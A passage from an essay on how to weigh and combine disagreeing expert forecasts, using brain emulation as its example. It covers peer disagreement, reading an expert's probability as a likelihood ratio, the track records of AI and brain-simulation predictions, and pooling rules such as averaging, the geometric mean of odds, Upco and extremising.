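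Richard Feldman originally took a stricter position. He argued that a body of evidence can justify only one attitude to a claim, whether belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. He concluded that two people who have shared all their evidence and still disagree should both suspend judgment. His premise resembles Aumann's common prior, because under either assumption two people who respond correctly to the same evidence can't end up with opposite beliefs. Feldman later adopted the total evidence view.

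His original rule is hard to apply to forecasts. If suspending judgment meant having a credence of 50%, Erik would have to move from 10% to 50%, well past the average of their two numbers. If Dana and Erik disagreed just as strongly about whether emulation will arrive by 2080, they would have to give that date 50% too, which would leave no chance of emulation arriving between 2080 and 2100. If suspending judgment means having no credence, they avoid that result but have no probability to use when deciding whether to pay for brain preservation. The rule also seems not to apply to forecasters at 10% and 30%, since neither believes that emulation will arrive in time.

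Biro and Lampert doubt that strict peers can disagree at all, because two people who had the same evidence and equal abilities, and used those abilities equally well, would reach the same conclusion. Near-peers can disagree, but they think this only gives each person a reason to check their reasoning and isn't evidence that either is wrong. If Dana checked hers and found no mistake, she could apparently stay at 60%. But if Erik is about as likely as Dana to judge such questions correctly, his answer is some evidence about the truth, whether or not she finds a mistake in her reasoning.

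### Which assumption fails among emulation forecasters

Many of the neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues seemed unaware of how divided their field was, so they probably lacked common knowledge of one another's views. Publishing the results partly solves this problem. It is also less of a problem for people such as Byrnes and Hanson, who have made their views public.

Some forecasters also fail to update as Bayesians would. The surveyed neuroscientists' predicted dates didn't fit their doubts about whether emulation is possible, which suggests that some of them gave inconsistent answers. They could correct this kind of mistake once someone pointed it out.

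Different priors are harder to deal with. If Dana and Erik agree on the likelihood ratio of a new piece of evidence, they both multiply their odds by that number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. Dana's 60% is odds of 1.5 and Erik's 10% is odds of 1/9, which makes her odds 13.5 times his. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise them to about 94% and 53%. They would need a ratio of about 100 to come within eight points of each other, at 99% and 92%, and most of the evidence on emulation is far weaker.

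But Dana and Erik may once have shared a prior, despite their different forecasts. Aaronson points out that if someone blames a difference in priors on careers, friends or teachers, we can always go back to a time before those influences. If two people had the same prior then, they have simply had different experiences since, and experience is a kind of evidence. Cowen and Hanson add that nobody's DNA could hold detailed opinions on every subject people argue about. Dana may have spent ten years watching software get better at tracing neurons, while Erik spent them on worm models that didn't work. They have read the same papers, but neither has been able to pass on everything they learned in those years.

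To the extent that this explains their disagreement, Aumann's reasoning still applies, and each should treat the other's number as a summary of experience they themselves lack. Dana can't defend her 60% just by pointing to what she has seen, because Erik has seen things she hasn't. She has to argue that he reasons worse about this question or that her starting point was more likely to be accurate, and either claim needs evidence that doesn't assume her forecast is right.

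## How to read one expert's probability as evidence

Dana and Erik could go through the papers together, but most people who wonder about emulation can't. They know only that one neuroscientist says 75% and another says 10%. They can learn from an expert's number if they treat the expert as approximately Bayesian, meaning that the stated probability is roughly what Bayes' rule would give from the expert's prior and evidence.

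### From a probability to a likelihood ratio

For such an expert,

stated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of her evidence.

The onlooker already has her own prior, so she needs only the expert's likelihood ratio, which reflects what the expert has learned about brains. To get it, she should divide the expert's stated odds by the expert's prior odds. She should then multiply her own prior odds by that ratio.

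In the memory prize example, two neuroscientists give probabilities of 75% and 10% to the claim that a map of the synapses captures most long-term memories. If both started at even odds, their stated odds of 3 and 1/9 are also the likelihood ratios of their evidence, which differ 27-fold. An onlooker with a prior of 20%, or odds of 1/4, would move to odds of 3/4 (43%) if she heard only the optimist, and to odds of 1/36 (about 3%) if she heard only the pessimist.

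But if both neuroscientists have seen the same evidence, its likelihood ratio can't be both 3 and 1/9. Evidence on this claim is thin, so the true ratio is probably not far from 1. If it is 2 and both experts read the evidence correctly, the optimist must have started at 60% and the pessimist at about 5%, and the whole 27-fold gap in their odds comes from their priors. If they started with the same prior, at least one of them has badly misread the evidence. Either way, most of the gap comes from the experts' priors or mistakes, so an onlooker can learn little about memory from it.

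The onlooker's answer therefore depends heavily on what she assumes about the expert's prior. The table shows what she should conclude from the optimist's 75%.

| Expert's prior | Implied likelihood ratio | Onlooker moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% | 2 | 33% |
| 75% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | 1/3 | 8% |

In the last row the expert has seen something discouraging, and her 75% is evidence against the claim, although it sounds like support.

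Even odds are an especially poor guess at an expert's prior for when emulation will arrive, because the chance of it arriving by 2075 and the chance by 2100 can't sensibly both be 50%. It is better to ask the expert what she used to think. Hanson went from at least 5% to 80% on whether his book about emulations would prove a useful guide, so his odds rose from at least 1 to 19 to 4 to 1, a ratio of at most 76. The true ratio may be much smaller, because 5% was only a lower limit and he may have changed his mind by rethinking old evidence.

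### Discounting the ratio

An onlooker who only partly trusts an expert's reading of the evidence can raise the ratio to a power w between 0 and 1:

new odds = onlooker's prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ʷ.

She accepts the ratio in full at w = 1 and ignores it at w = 0. If her prior is 20% and both neuroscientists started at even odds, her results are as follows.

| Power w | After hearing 75% | After hearing 10% |
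|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 13% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

Raising an expert's ratio to the power w can correct exactly for double counting, a common mistake. If she counts every piece of evidence twice, her ratio is the square of what it should be, and w = 0.5 restores the correct value. Treating Eon's virtual fly and the 2024 feeding model as separate successes is a mistake of this kind. For most other errors, w is only a rough measure of trust, and the formula doesn't determine how large it should be.

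When the onlooker already knows some of the expert's evidence, she should divide that part out rather than discount the expert's ratio. If the optimist's ratio of 3 includes a factor of 2 from a paper that the onlooker has already taken into account, only a factor of 1.5 is new, and she should move from 20% to 27%.

### Deferring to information or to judgment

Elga distinguishes two ways people defer to a weather forecaster when they adopt her 60% chance of rain. They defer to her information, because she has all the data they have and more, and to her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from the data. Either can fail without the other. If she is drunk, she may draw foolish conclusions from excellent data. She may also reason perfectly but not know that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds.

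If the sober forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, the listener should not copy her number. He should estimate what she would say if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes this with P for the listener's probabilities, P′ for the forecaster's, and X for what only the listener knows. Someone who defers to both her information and her judgment follows

P(rain, given that she has P′) = P′(rain),

and treats her, in Elga's terms, as an expert. Someone who defers only to her judgment follows

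P(rain, given that she has P′) = P′(rain, given X),

and treats her as a guru.

Suppose a judge for the memory prize has seen a winning entry that nobody has announced. She respects the pessimistic neuroscientist's judgment, but the neuroscientist's 10% is out of date because it doesn't account for the win. Both neuroscientists thought a win would have a likelihood ratio of 10, so the judge should use the 53% that the pessimist would reach after hearing the news.

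Most onlookers know less than the expert. But the best evidence on emulation is public, so someone who has read about the fly experiments and the cost of mapping already has much of the expert's information. The expert can add what she has learned from unpublished failed experiments, as well as her judgment, though the onlooker has to decide how much of that judgment to accept. An onlooker who adopts the expert's likelihood ratio accepts her reading of the evidence but not her prior, which also shapes her opinions.

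Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, her listeners would conclude that she was crazy rather than believe her. People can also be wrong about who is a good adviser. Elga doesn't say how far to trust any particular kind of adviser, calling this a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". For emulation, someone judging an expert's probability has to look at how well people have forecast similar things.

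### How well experts have predicted AI

The closest large set of forecasts is about artificial intelligence. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year, either the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance or the midpoint of the predictor's range.

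The predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 that the paper attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. There was little support for the popular theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

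Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to predict AI poorly, because psychologists have found that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead gets almost none. If a forecaster would answer "about twenty years" in any decade, whatever the evidence, her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it provides no evidence about the date.

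The comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, and counted the 62 marked "expert authority" as predictions by experts. That category would exclude an expert who gave arguments for her date and include a journalist who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared as both experts and non-experts.

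Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, and Grace published his figures.

| Predictors | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The figures for "others" match one and four predictions out of eight.

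In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a post with the same title as Grace's, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that there was still a case against relying on AI experts' forecasts, because their predictions disagree widely, many have failed, and psychological research gives little reason to expect better. The corrected data are consistent with that view, but they no longer show that experts know no more than non-experts. They can't show that experts know more, either, because groups can make different predictions without any of them being right. The same problem arises with the neuroscientists surveyed about emulation, because expertise made no significant difference to their answers about decoding.

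Experts have done better on nearer and narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an expert survey on milestones such as winning the World Series of Poker. It found six predictions too early and six too late, most by only a little. An onlooker might reasonably use a higher w for a neuroscientist's forecast of next year's fly experiments than for her forecast of a human emulation.

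### What past brain projects promised and delivered

The deadlines for a few promises to simulate whole brains have also passed. The best-known promise came from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), who founded its Blue Brain Project in 2005. In a TED talk on 22 July 2009, he said he would simulate the human brain in a computer and that "We can do it within 10 years", according to Orbiter (2019).

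| Promise | Made | Due | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: simulate a human brain | 2009 | 2019 | Missed |
| Markram: the Human Brain Project will simulate a human brain at the level of cells | About 2013 | About 2023 | Missed |
| Human Brain Project: lay the technical foundation for computer-based brain research | 2012 | 2023 | Achieved, according to the project |
| Markram: a first draft of a whole mouse brain | 2020 | 2024 to 2028 | Not yet due, but Blue Brain closed in 2024 |

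In 2020, the journalist Ruairi Mackenzie asked Markram whether he had failed (*The Markram Interviews Part Three*). Markram replied that the digital brain was incomplete but that Blue Brain had passed most of its key milestones. He had expected neuroscientists to share far more data than they did. He also called his public claims "vision statements" and said the grants had set out more specific goals, which independent scientists reviewed.

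Blue Brain's researchers built a detailed model of a small circuit of rodent cortex, published an atlas of the cells in a mouse brain, and developed an algorithm that placed 88 billion synapses among the roughly 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex. But the algorithm predicted those synapses from sparse data about which regions connect, so the result would not contain any particular mouse's memories. Markram told Mackenzie that the human brain was not yet on the project's roadmap and would need a computer 1,000 times as powerful as the one the project used.

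EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* now describes the mission as completed, because the team developed all the main algorithms for building faithful digital copies of the brain. It defines the mission as working out how to build a brain, a much easier goal than the one promised in 2009.

The Human Brain Project, which Markram also founded, ran from 2013 to 2023 with about 500 scientists. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the European project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, built a detailed map of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, and began a trial of personalised brain models for epilepsy surgery that recruited 356 people. They did not simulate a whole human brain. The project says it met its formal 2012 goal of laying foundations,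 but that goal was so broad that the project could hardly have failed to meet it.

Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If winning a grant requires a bold promise, applicants will make one whether or not they can keep it. An onlooker should therefore not treat "we can do it within 10 years" as a credence of about 90% and calculate a likelihood ratio from it.

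These failures are good evidence about Markram's dates but weak evidence about other people's. Many neuroscientists doubted the plan from the start, and its failure makes their judgment look better. However, it was easy to predict that nobody would simulate a human brain by 2023. Sandberg's model gave emulation only a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, even assuming that it ever arrives, and the median neuroscientist gave a later date than the model. Both forecasts made failure by 2023 almost certain, so the failure doesn't help us choose between Sandberg's 2064 and the neuroscientists' 2125.

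### Who makes forecasts, and what they stand to gain

People who expect a technology to work are more likely to spend their careers on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this makes AI researchers' forecasts too early, especially those of researchers working on general AI. In its data, the typical researcher working on general AI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Selection might explain all or only some of that gap, because the researchers working on general AI might also know something the others don't. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compares the curves that selection, over-optimistic planning and real expertise would produce, and finds them too similar to tell apart.

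Early dates also get more publicity. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the resulting bias in AI predictions at less than a decade. The bias may well be larger for emulation, because someone who thinks emulation is impossible has little reason to write a roadmap or model its arrival date.

Selection of this kind mostly affects an expert's prior, so the onlooker can allow for it when she works out the ratio. If she thinks people who study emulation typically started at 60%, an expert's 75% implies a ratio of 2, rather than the 3 it would imply if they had started at 50%. The same correction makes pessimism from inside the field more persuasive. If an expert started at 60% and now says 10%, the implied ratio is 1/13.5, which would lower the onlooker's own probability from 20% to just under 2%.

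Some forecasters also have a commercial or personal stake. Eon Systems benefits if people believe it has uploaded a fly. Robert McIntyre, who discussed uploading a human within five years, represented a brain-preservation company. Hayworth campaigns for brain preservation. Of the 46 people invited to take the biostasis survey, 22 answered. They work in a field that makes little sense unless someone can eventually revive the people it preserves, and 23% of them had a role in funding or investment. People from Nectome and from Alcor, which stores preserved people, co-wrote the survey.

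Sceptics can have interests too. In 2014 Markram and two colleagues cut much of the cognitive neuroscience from the Human Brain Project, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter criticising how the project was run. They had good reasons to object, and some also had funding at risk.

An expert's stake in a technology changes how surprising her forecast is, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Suppose a company founder would express confidence in public 95% of the time if her method worked, and 80% of the time if it didn't. Her confidence has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.2, so an onlooker who gave the method a 20% chance of working should move only to 23%. If she expressed doubt, the ratio would be 5/20, or 1/4, and the onlooker should fall to 6%. For the same reason, the doubtful answers in the biostasis survey may be the most informative. McKenzie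 and colleagues asked which measurements would convince practitioners that a preserved brain still held most of a person's memories, and four of the 21 who answered said that no indirect measurement could.

### Why track records help less with the neuroscience

Forecasters often avoid expert bias by looking at how long similar projects took. Sandberg did this for brain scanning, comparing it with the sequencing of the human genome. He warned that for turning a scan into a working model, the right comparison would become clear too late to help.

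Armstrong and Sotala draw a related distinction between "grind" and insight. Grind needs mainly money and hard work, and people can predict fairly well how long it will take. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, rarely miss their release dates by absurd margins. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala thought emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which anyone had made a convincing case that grind was enough.

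The comparison with sequencing the genome is too optimistic about the part of the work that Sandberg found hardest to predict. It is fair if modelling a neuron from its structure needs only more measurements, but if that needs several new ideas, proving the Riemann hypothesis may be a closer comparison. A successful mouse emulation would largely settle which is right, but most of the wait that forecasters want to estimate might be over by then.

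The onlooker should therefore not apply the same value of w to all of an expert's forecasts. A microscopist's forecast of scanning costs should get a value near 1, because it concerns engineering, where feedback is frequent. Her forecast of when scientists will infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure should get a much lower value. Sandberg suggests that breaking the problem into smaller parts might reduce the uncertainty. It would also let experts build a track record on the parts that researchers can test within a few years.

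### When an expert is not approximately Bayesian

The method requires an expert with consistent beliefs, which some experts don't have. Many of the surveyed neuroscientists seem to have given dates for human emulation that didn't fit their doubts about whether it was possible. AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for machines that outperform people at every task and for the full automation of labour. The LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* considers several explanations for that gap and finds none completely satisfactory. When an expert's answer depends so much on the wording of the question, it doesn't reflect a single likelihood ratio.

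The arithmetic also fails when an expert is certain. If she says emulation will never happen, her odds are zero, and anyone who multiplies by them must also conclude that it will never happen. Figures close to certainty are nearly as bad, because going from 99% to 99.9% raises the odds about tenfold, and few people can tell those two levels of confidence apart.

In such cases the onlooker can treat the expert's statement as an event and ask how probable it was either way:

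likelihood ratio = P(she says this, if the claim is true) / P(she says this, if it is false).

An onlooker can weigh an expert's statement by comparing how often experts would make it if emulation were going to happen with how often they would make it if emulation were impossible. If the expert is Bayesian, reads her evidence correctly and has a known prior, this gives the same answer as dividing her odds by her prior odds, but it also works for promises, slogans and flat denials. Suppose half of neuroscientists would say "never" if emulation were impossible, and a tenth would say it if emulation were going to happen. The ratio is 0.1/0.5, or 1/5, so an onlooker who gave emulation a 20% chance would fall to about 5% on hearing one of them say "never". However, the onlooker has to guess these frequencies, and the records on AI and on brain projects give only a rough idea of them.

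Asking an expert about a particular experiment is often better than asking about the final claim. The two neuroscientists disagree about how memories are stored, but they agree that a win for the memory prize would have a likelihood ratio of 10, so an onlooker could take that figure from either of them. If someone then won the prize, she would multiply her own odds of 1/4 by 10 and reach a probability of 71%, without having to work out where the 75% and the 10% came from.

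## How to combine experts who have seen the same evidence

An onlooker who has heard both neuroscientists still needs a single probability that a map of the synapses captures most long-term memories. One expert puts it at 75% and the other at 10%. Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities into one by a formula. Three common formulas give answers from 25% to 42.5% for these two numbers, because each formula is correct for a different relationship between the experts' evidence.

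### Four rules for two experts

The plain average is correct when exactly one of two situations holds, each expert's probability is right for one of them, and nobody knows which situation it is. If the first situation has probability w, then

P(claim) = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂,

which is the plain average when w is 1/2. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer is yes with a probability of 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one meant, the overall probability is 55%. The same reasoning gives 42.5% for the neuroscientists if exactly one of them has read the evidence correctly and the onlooker has no idea which.

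Multiplying the odds is correct when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose everyone, including the onlooker, starts with the same prior odds, r. An expert whose odds are now o₁ must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of o₁/r, and a colleague at o₂ must have seen evidence with a ratio of o₂/r. If the two bodies of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, their ratios multiply:

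odds = r × (o₁/r) × (o₂/r) = o₁ × o₂ / r.

When the prior odds are even, r is 1 and the formula reduces to o₁ × o₂. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this rule Upco in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. For the neuroscientists, it gives odds of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

Under Upco, two experts who agree can make an onlooker more confident than either of them. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from David Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage, and an equally qualified colleague who worked separately is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, even though her colleague's opinion supports hers. Upco multiplies their odds, which raises her confidence above 99.8%.

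The result also depends on everyone's priors. If the onlooker's prior differs from the experts', she should multiply her own prior odds by the two likelihood ratios.

| Onlooker's prior | Both experts' prior | Onlooker's probability after hearing 75% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 20% | 57% |

The last figure is the highest because an expert who moved from 20% to 75% must have seen strong evidence, while one who moved from 20% to 10% needed only weak evidence.

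The geometric mean of the odds is √(o₁ × o₂), which for the neuroscientists is about 0.58, or a probability of 37%. It counts each expert as half a source. If both have seen the same evidence and read it the same way, their odds are equal and the geometric mean leaves them unchanged. Tammet and colleagues show that it is also exact for experts with separate evidence who both exaggerate by squaring their odds, because taking the square root undoes the squaring. Such an expert reports odds of 16 when the evidence justifies odds of 4.

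Full Bayesian updating treats the pair of answers as one piece of evidence:

odds = prior odds × P(both answers, if the claim is true) / P(both answers, if it is false).

Suppose the onlooker starts at even odds and thinks she would hear this pair of answers 4% of the time if the claim is true and 6% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2/3, so her probability falls to 40%. Easwaran and colleagues regard this as the correct method and the formulas as shortcuts, but few people could carry it out. If two experts each give probabilities for two claims, in steps of 10%, there are more than 300,000 combinations of facts and answers, and the onlooker needs a probability for each.

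| Rule | Result for 75% and 10% | When it is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.5% | One expert's reading is correct, and each is equally likely to be the one |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% | The experts repeat the same evidence, or have separate evidence and square their odds |
| Multiplying odds (Upco) | 25% | The evidence is independent, and everyone started at even odds |
| Full Bayesian updating | 40% in the example | Always, if the onlooker has the necessary probabilities |

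### Why ten readers of one report are not ten sources

Suppose ten people start at even odds and read the same report on memory, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. All ten say 75%. Someone who multiplies their odds gets 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and becomes 99.998% sure, because she counts the same report ten times. Averaging their probabilities or taking the geometric mean of their odds gives the correct answer, 75%. If each person had instead read a different, independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3, 99.998% would be correct.

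Most groups of experts fall between these extremes. Suppose that n experts are equally well informed and started at even odds, and that the errors in the logarithms of their odds follow bell curves, with the same correlation c between every pair. The correct combination is then

odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)ʷ, where w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)c).

The formula multiplies the odds when there is no correlation (w = 1) and takes their geometric mean when correlation is perfect (w = 1/n).

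| Correlation between experts' errors | Independent experts that ten are worth | Result if all ten say 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.998% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |

Adding more experts soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand of them are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Experts can also become less independent by talking to each other. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, a woman gives a claim 80%, and two other people with separate evidence give it 60% each. If she multiplies all three odds, she reaches 90%. But if the other two have already combined their views, each will tell her 69%, and multiplying both their odds by hers gives 95%, which counts their evidence twice. As with a single expert's double-counted evidence, raising their odds to the power 1/2 before multiplying corrects this and gives 90%.

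Forecasts of brain emulation also rely on overlapping evidence, as Schons's essay and the LessWrong memo do. The neuroscientists who answered the survey have read many of the same papers, so their answers provide much less evidence than 230 independent answers would.

### When the overlap can't explain the gap

*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) uses marbles to show how much overlap in evidence matters. Carmen has an urn of 25 black and 25 white marbles. She marks one with invisible ink and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. Ivy counts the marbles of each color in the jar, and if seven of the ten are white, she gives a 70% chance that the marked marble is white. Carmen then replaces some of the nine unmarked marbles with random ones and shows the jar to Zack, who gives his own probability. A listener hears both probabilities and knows how many marbles Carmen replaced.

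If she replaced all nine, multiplying the odds gives exactly the right answer. If she replaced fewer, Weatherson finds that a simple formula comes close:

probability = (1 − k) × (result from the geometric mean) + k × (result from multiplying),

where k is the listener's estimate of the share of the evidence that is independent. For 75% and 10%, a k of one half gives 31%.

But two experts who shared half their marbles could never be that far apart. Each replaced marble changes the proportion of white ones by at most ten percentage points, so Ivy can't say 80% and Zack 10% unless Carmen replaced at least seven of the nine. Similarly, a few papers that only one neuroscientist has read probably don't explain a gap of 65 points, which is another reason to attribute most of that gap to priors or mistakes.

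When experts read the same evidence differently, Easwaran and colleagues suggest multiplying the experts' odds on how strongly the evidence supports the claim, not their odds on the claim itself. Suppose a perfect reader of the memory literature would give the claim either 80% or 5%. The optimist's 75% then means she is 93% sure the right figure is 80%, and the pessimist's 10% means he is 93% sure it is 5%. If they are equally good judges and make mistakes independently, their odds cancel. The onlooker should then consider the two figures equally likely and so give the claim a probability of 42.5%, the same as the plain average of the two experts' forecasts.

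The match with the average depends on the experts being equally sure of their readings. If the two possible figures were 90% and 5%, the optimist would be only 82% sure of her reading and the pessimist 94% sure of his, and the same method would give 24%. Someone who doesn't know how sure each expert is has no reason to favour either, so the plain average is a reasonable default.

Weatherson also considers a case where one expert has seen more evidence than the other, but the listener doesn't know which. Strong views usually come from more evidence, so the listener should roughly adopt whichever probability is further from the prior. With a prior of 50%, that would be the pessimist's 10%. With a prior of 20%, it would be the optimist's 75%, because the optimist's odds are 12 times the prior odds, while the pessimist's are a little under half the prior odds.

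### Whether averaging is compatible with Bayes' rule

Suppose an onlooker would adopt either neuroscientist's probability if she heard it alone, because each knows everything she knows and more. If the pessimist then learned for certain that the claim was false, he would say 0%, and she should too, whatever the optimist said. Averaging his 0% equally with the optimist's 75% would instead give her 37.5%. A weighted average would be right only if the optimist's weight were zero, but if the optimist had learned the truth instead, the pessimist's weight would have to be zero, so no fixed pair of weights works in both cases.

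The conflict arises even if no one is certain. Let X and Y be the probabilities the two experts will report, and suppose the onlooker plans to adopt wX + (1 − w)Y, with w strictly between 0 and 1. After she hears only that X is 60%, her probability is 60%, so she must expect her final probability to average 60%. She must therefore expect Y to average 60% too. By the same argument, after hearing only Y, she must expect X to average whatever Y was. The average of X × Y must then equal both the average of X² and the average of Y², so the average of (X − Y)² is zero, which means the two experts never disagree.

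*Support for geometric pooling* (2020), by Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart, traces this result to a 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera and to later work by Richard Bradley, which Dawid and Mortera then qualified. The result applies to people who share a prior but have different evidence, so it doesn't rule out averaging the views of people who interpret the same evidence differently.

Easwaran and colleagues raise two further objections to averaging. One is that the result can depend on the order in which someone learns her colleagues' views. If she starts at 30%, averages that with one colleague's 50%, and then averages the result with another's 80%, she reaches 60%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she reaches 52.5%. She can avoid this by averaging all three views at once, but then she has to remember how many people have already influenced her.

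The other objection is that averaging can make unrelated events seem related. One person gives each of two coins a 1/3 chance of heads, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both treat the tosses as independent. Someone who averages their probabilities for every pair of results gives the second coin a 1/2 chance of heads, but raises that to 5/9 if she learns that the first coin landed heads.

That rise is wrong if both people are partly right about the coins, but correct if exactly one of them is right, because a head makes the person who predicted more heads more credible. Emulation forecasts may be similar. If an optimist expected both scanning and neuroscience to advance quickly, early success with scanning would make her more credible about neuroscience.

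Weatherson rejects pooling more generally, as a replacement for Bayesian updating, as a test of whether someone's priors are reasonable, and as an approximation of the Bayesian answer. If a listener can tell from Ivy's probability how many white marbles she saw, he should update on that number. In these examples the correct answer often lies outside the range of the experts' numbers, so a result that looks nothing like an average isn't necessarily a mistake. Once the listener estimates how much evidence the experts share, he can find a better approximation than either kind of mean.

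Someone weighing emulation forecasts rarely has such an estimate, and her experts may know each other's views and still disagree. Weatherson says his approach may not help with experts of that kind, and calls this problem the biggest open question in the area.

### How well simple rules work

Tammet and colleagues measured the loss from choosing the wrong rule by simulating pairs of experts whose relationship they had specified. They scored each rule in bits. If a rule loses 0.089 bits per question, a gambler who bet by it would have about 54% as much money after ten bets as one who knew the correct probabilities.

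| How the simulated experts were related | Loss from averaging | Loss from the geometric mean | Loss from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each was right about one of two possible cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| They had independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| They had independent evidence and squared their odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Across these three settings, the geometric mean has the smallest worst-case loss. This gives someone who can't tell how her experts are related some reason to prefer it, although real experts may not resemble any of the three pairs.

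Evidence from forecasts doesn't clearly favour either kind of mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts by an AI system and found that averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds, did not consistently beat the plain average. Failed runs, which the researchers recorded as 50%, distorted the geometric mean less. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the plain average falls by about nine percentage points and the geometric mean by about four.

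Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between a probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By this measure, the error of a plain average is also mathematically guaranteed to be no larger than the mean error of the forecasts that went into it. If the claim about memory is true, the neuroscientists' errors are 0.0625 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.436, while the error of their average forecast is 0.331. If the claim is false, their mean error is 0.286 and the error of their average forecast is 0.181. The average is better by 0.106 in both cases. It can still be much worse than the better expert's forecast, but an onlooker who can't tell which expert is better has no way to pick that forecast.

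In forecasting tournaments, where people compete to predict near-term events, organisers have often done better by extremising, or moving the combined forecast further from the prior. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin of unknown bias, like Aumann's. Two experts who have each seen one head both give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. That is the correct combined forecast if they saw the same toss, but if they saw different tosses it should be 3/4, which averaging their forecasts can't produce.

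The amount to extremise therefore depends on how much information the experts share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) concludes that extremising is almost always right when forecasters each hold part of the information, but that less is needed when each has already used nearly all of it. In the models of *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information experts share, the more often it is correct to do the opposite and move the average towards the prior.

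Tammet and colleagues cite two tournament studies from 2014, by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues, in which extremising improved the scores. Satopää's team raised the geometric mean of the odds to a power, and the best powers ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9. For the two neuroscientists, that range would give a combined forecast from 35% down to 10%. A tournament organiser can narrow the range by testing powers on earlier questions, but nobody has resolved questions about human emulation to test them on.

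Those powers also push forecasts away from 50%, which is often the wrong starting point. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) recommends pushing away from the experts' prior. The formula is then

odds = r × (geometric mean of odds / r)ᵍ,

where r is the prior odds and g is greater than 1. Suppose g is 1.5. With a prior of 50%, the neuroscientists' 37% falls to 30%. With a prior of 20% it rises to 47%, because 37% is already above the prior. An onlooker who doesn't know where the experts started can't even tell which way to move. Since most of the evidence on emulation is public, she should probably extremise very little or not at all.

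### How to combine dates

Experts who forecast when emulation will arrive give probabilities for a range of dates, and averaging two experts' medians discards most of that information. Suppose expert A expects emulation soon and gives it a 90% chance of ever arriving, while expert B expects it late and gives it a 40% chance. An equal mixture of their forecasts averages their probabilities for each date.

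| Emulation arrives | Expert A | Expert B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 45% | 1% | 23% |
| By 2075 | 81% | 2% | 41.5% |
| By 2100 | 88% | 5% | 46.5% |
| By 2150 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Ever | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Never | 10% | 60% | 35% |

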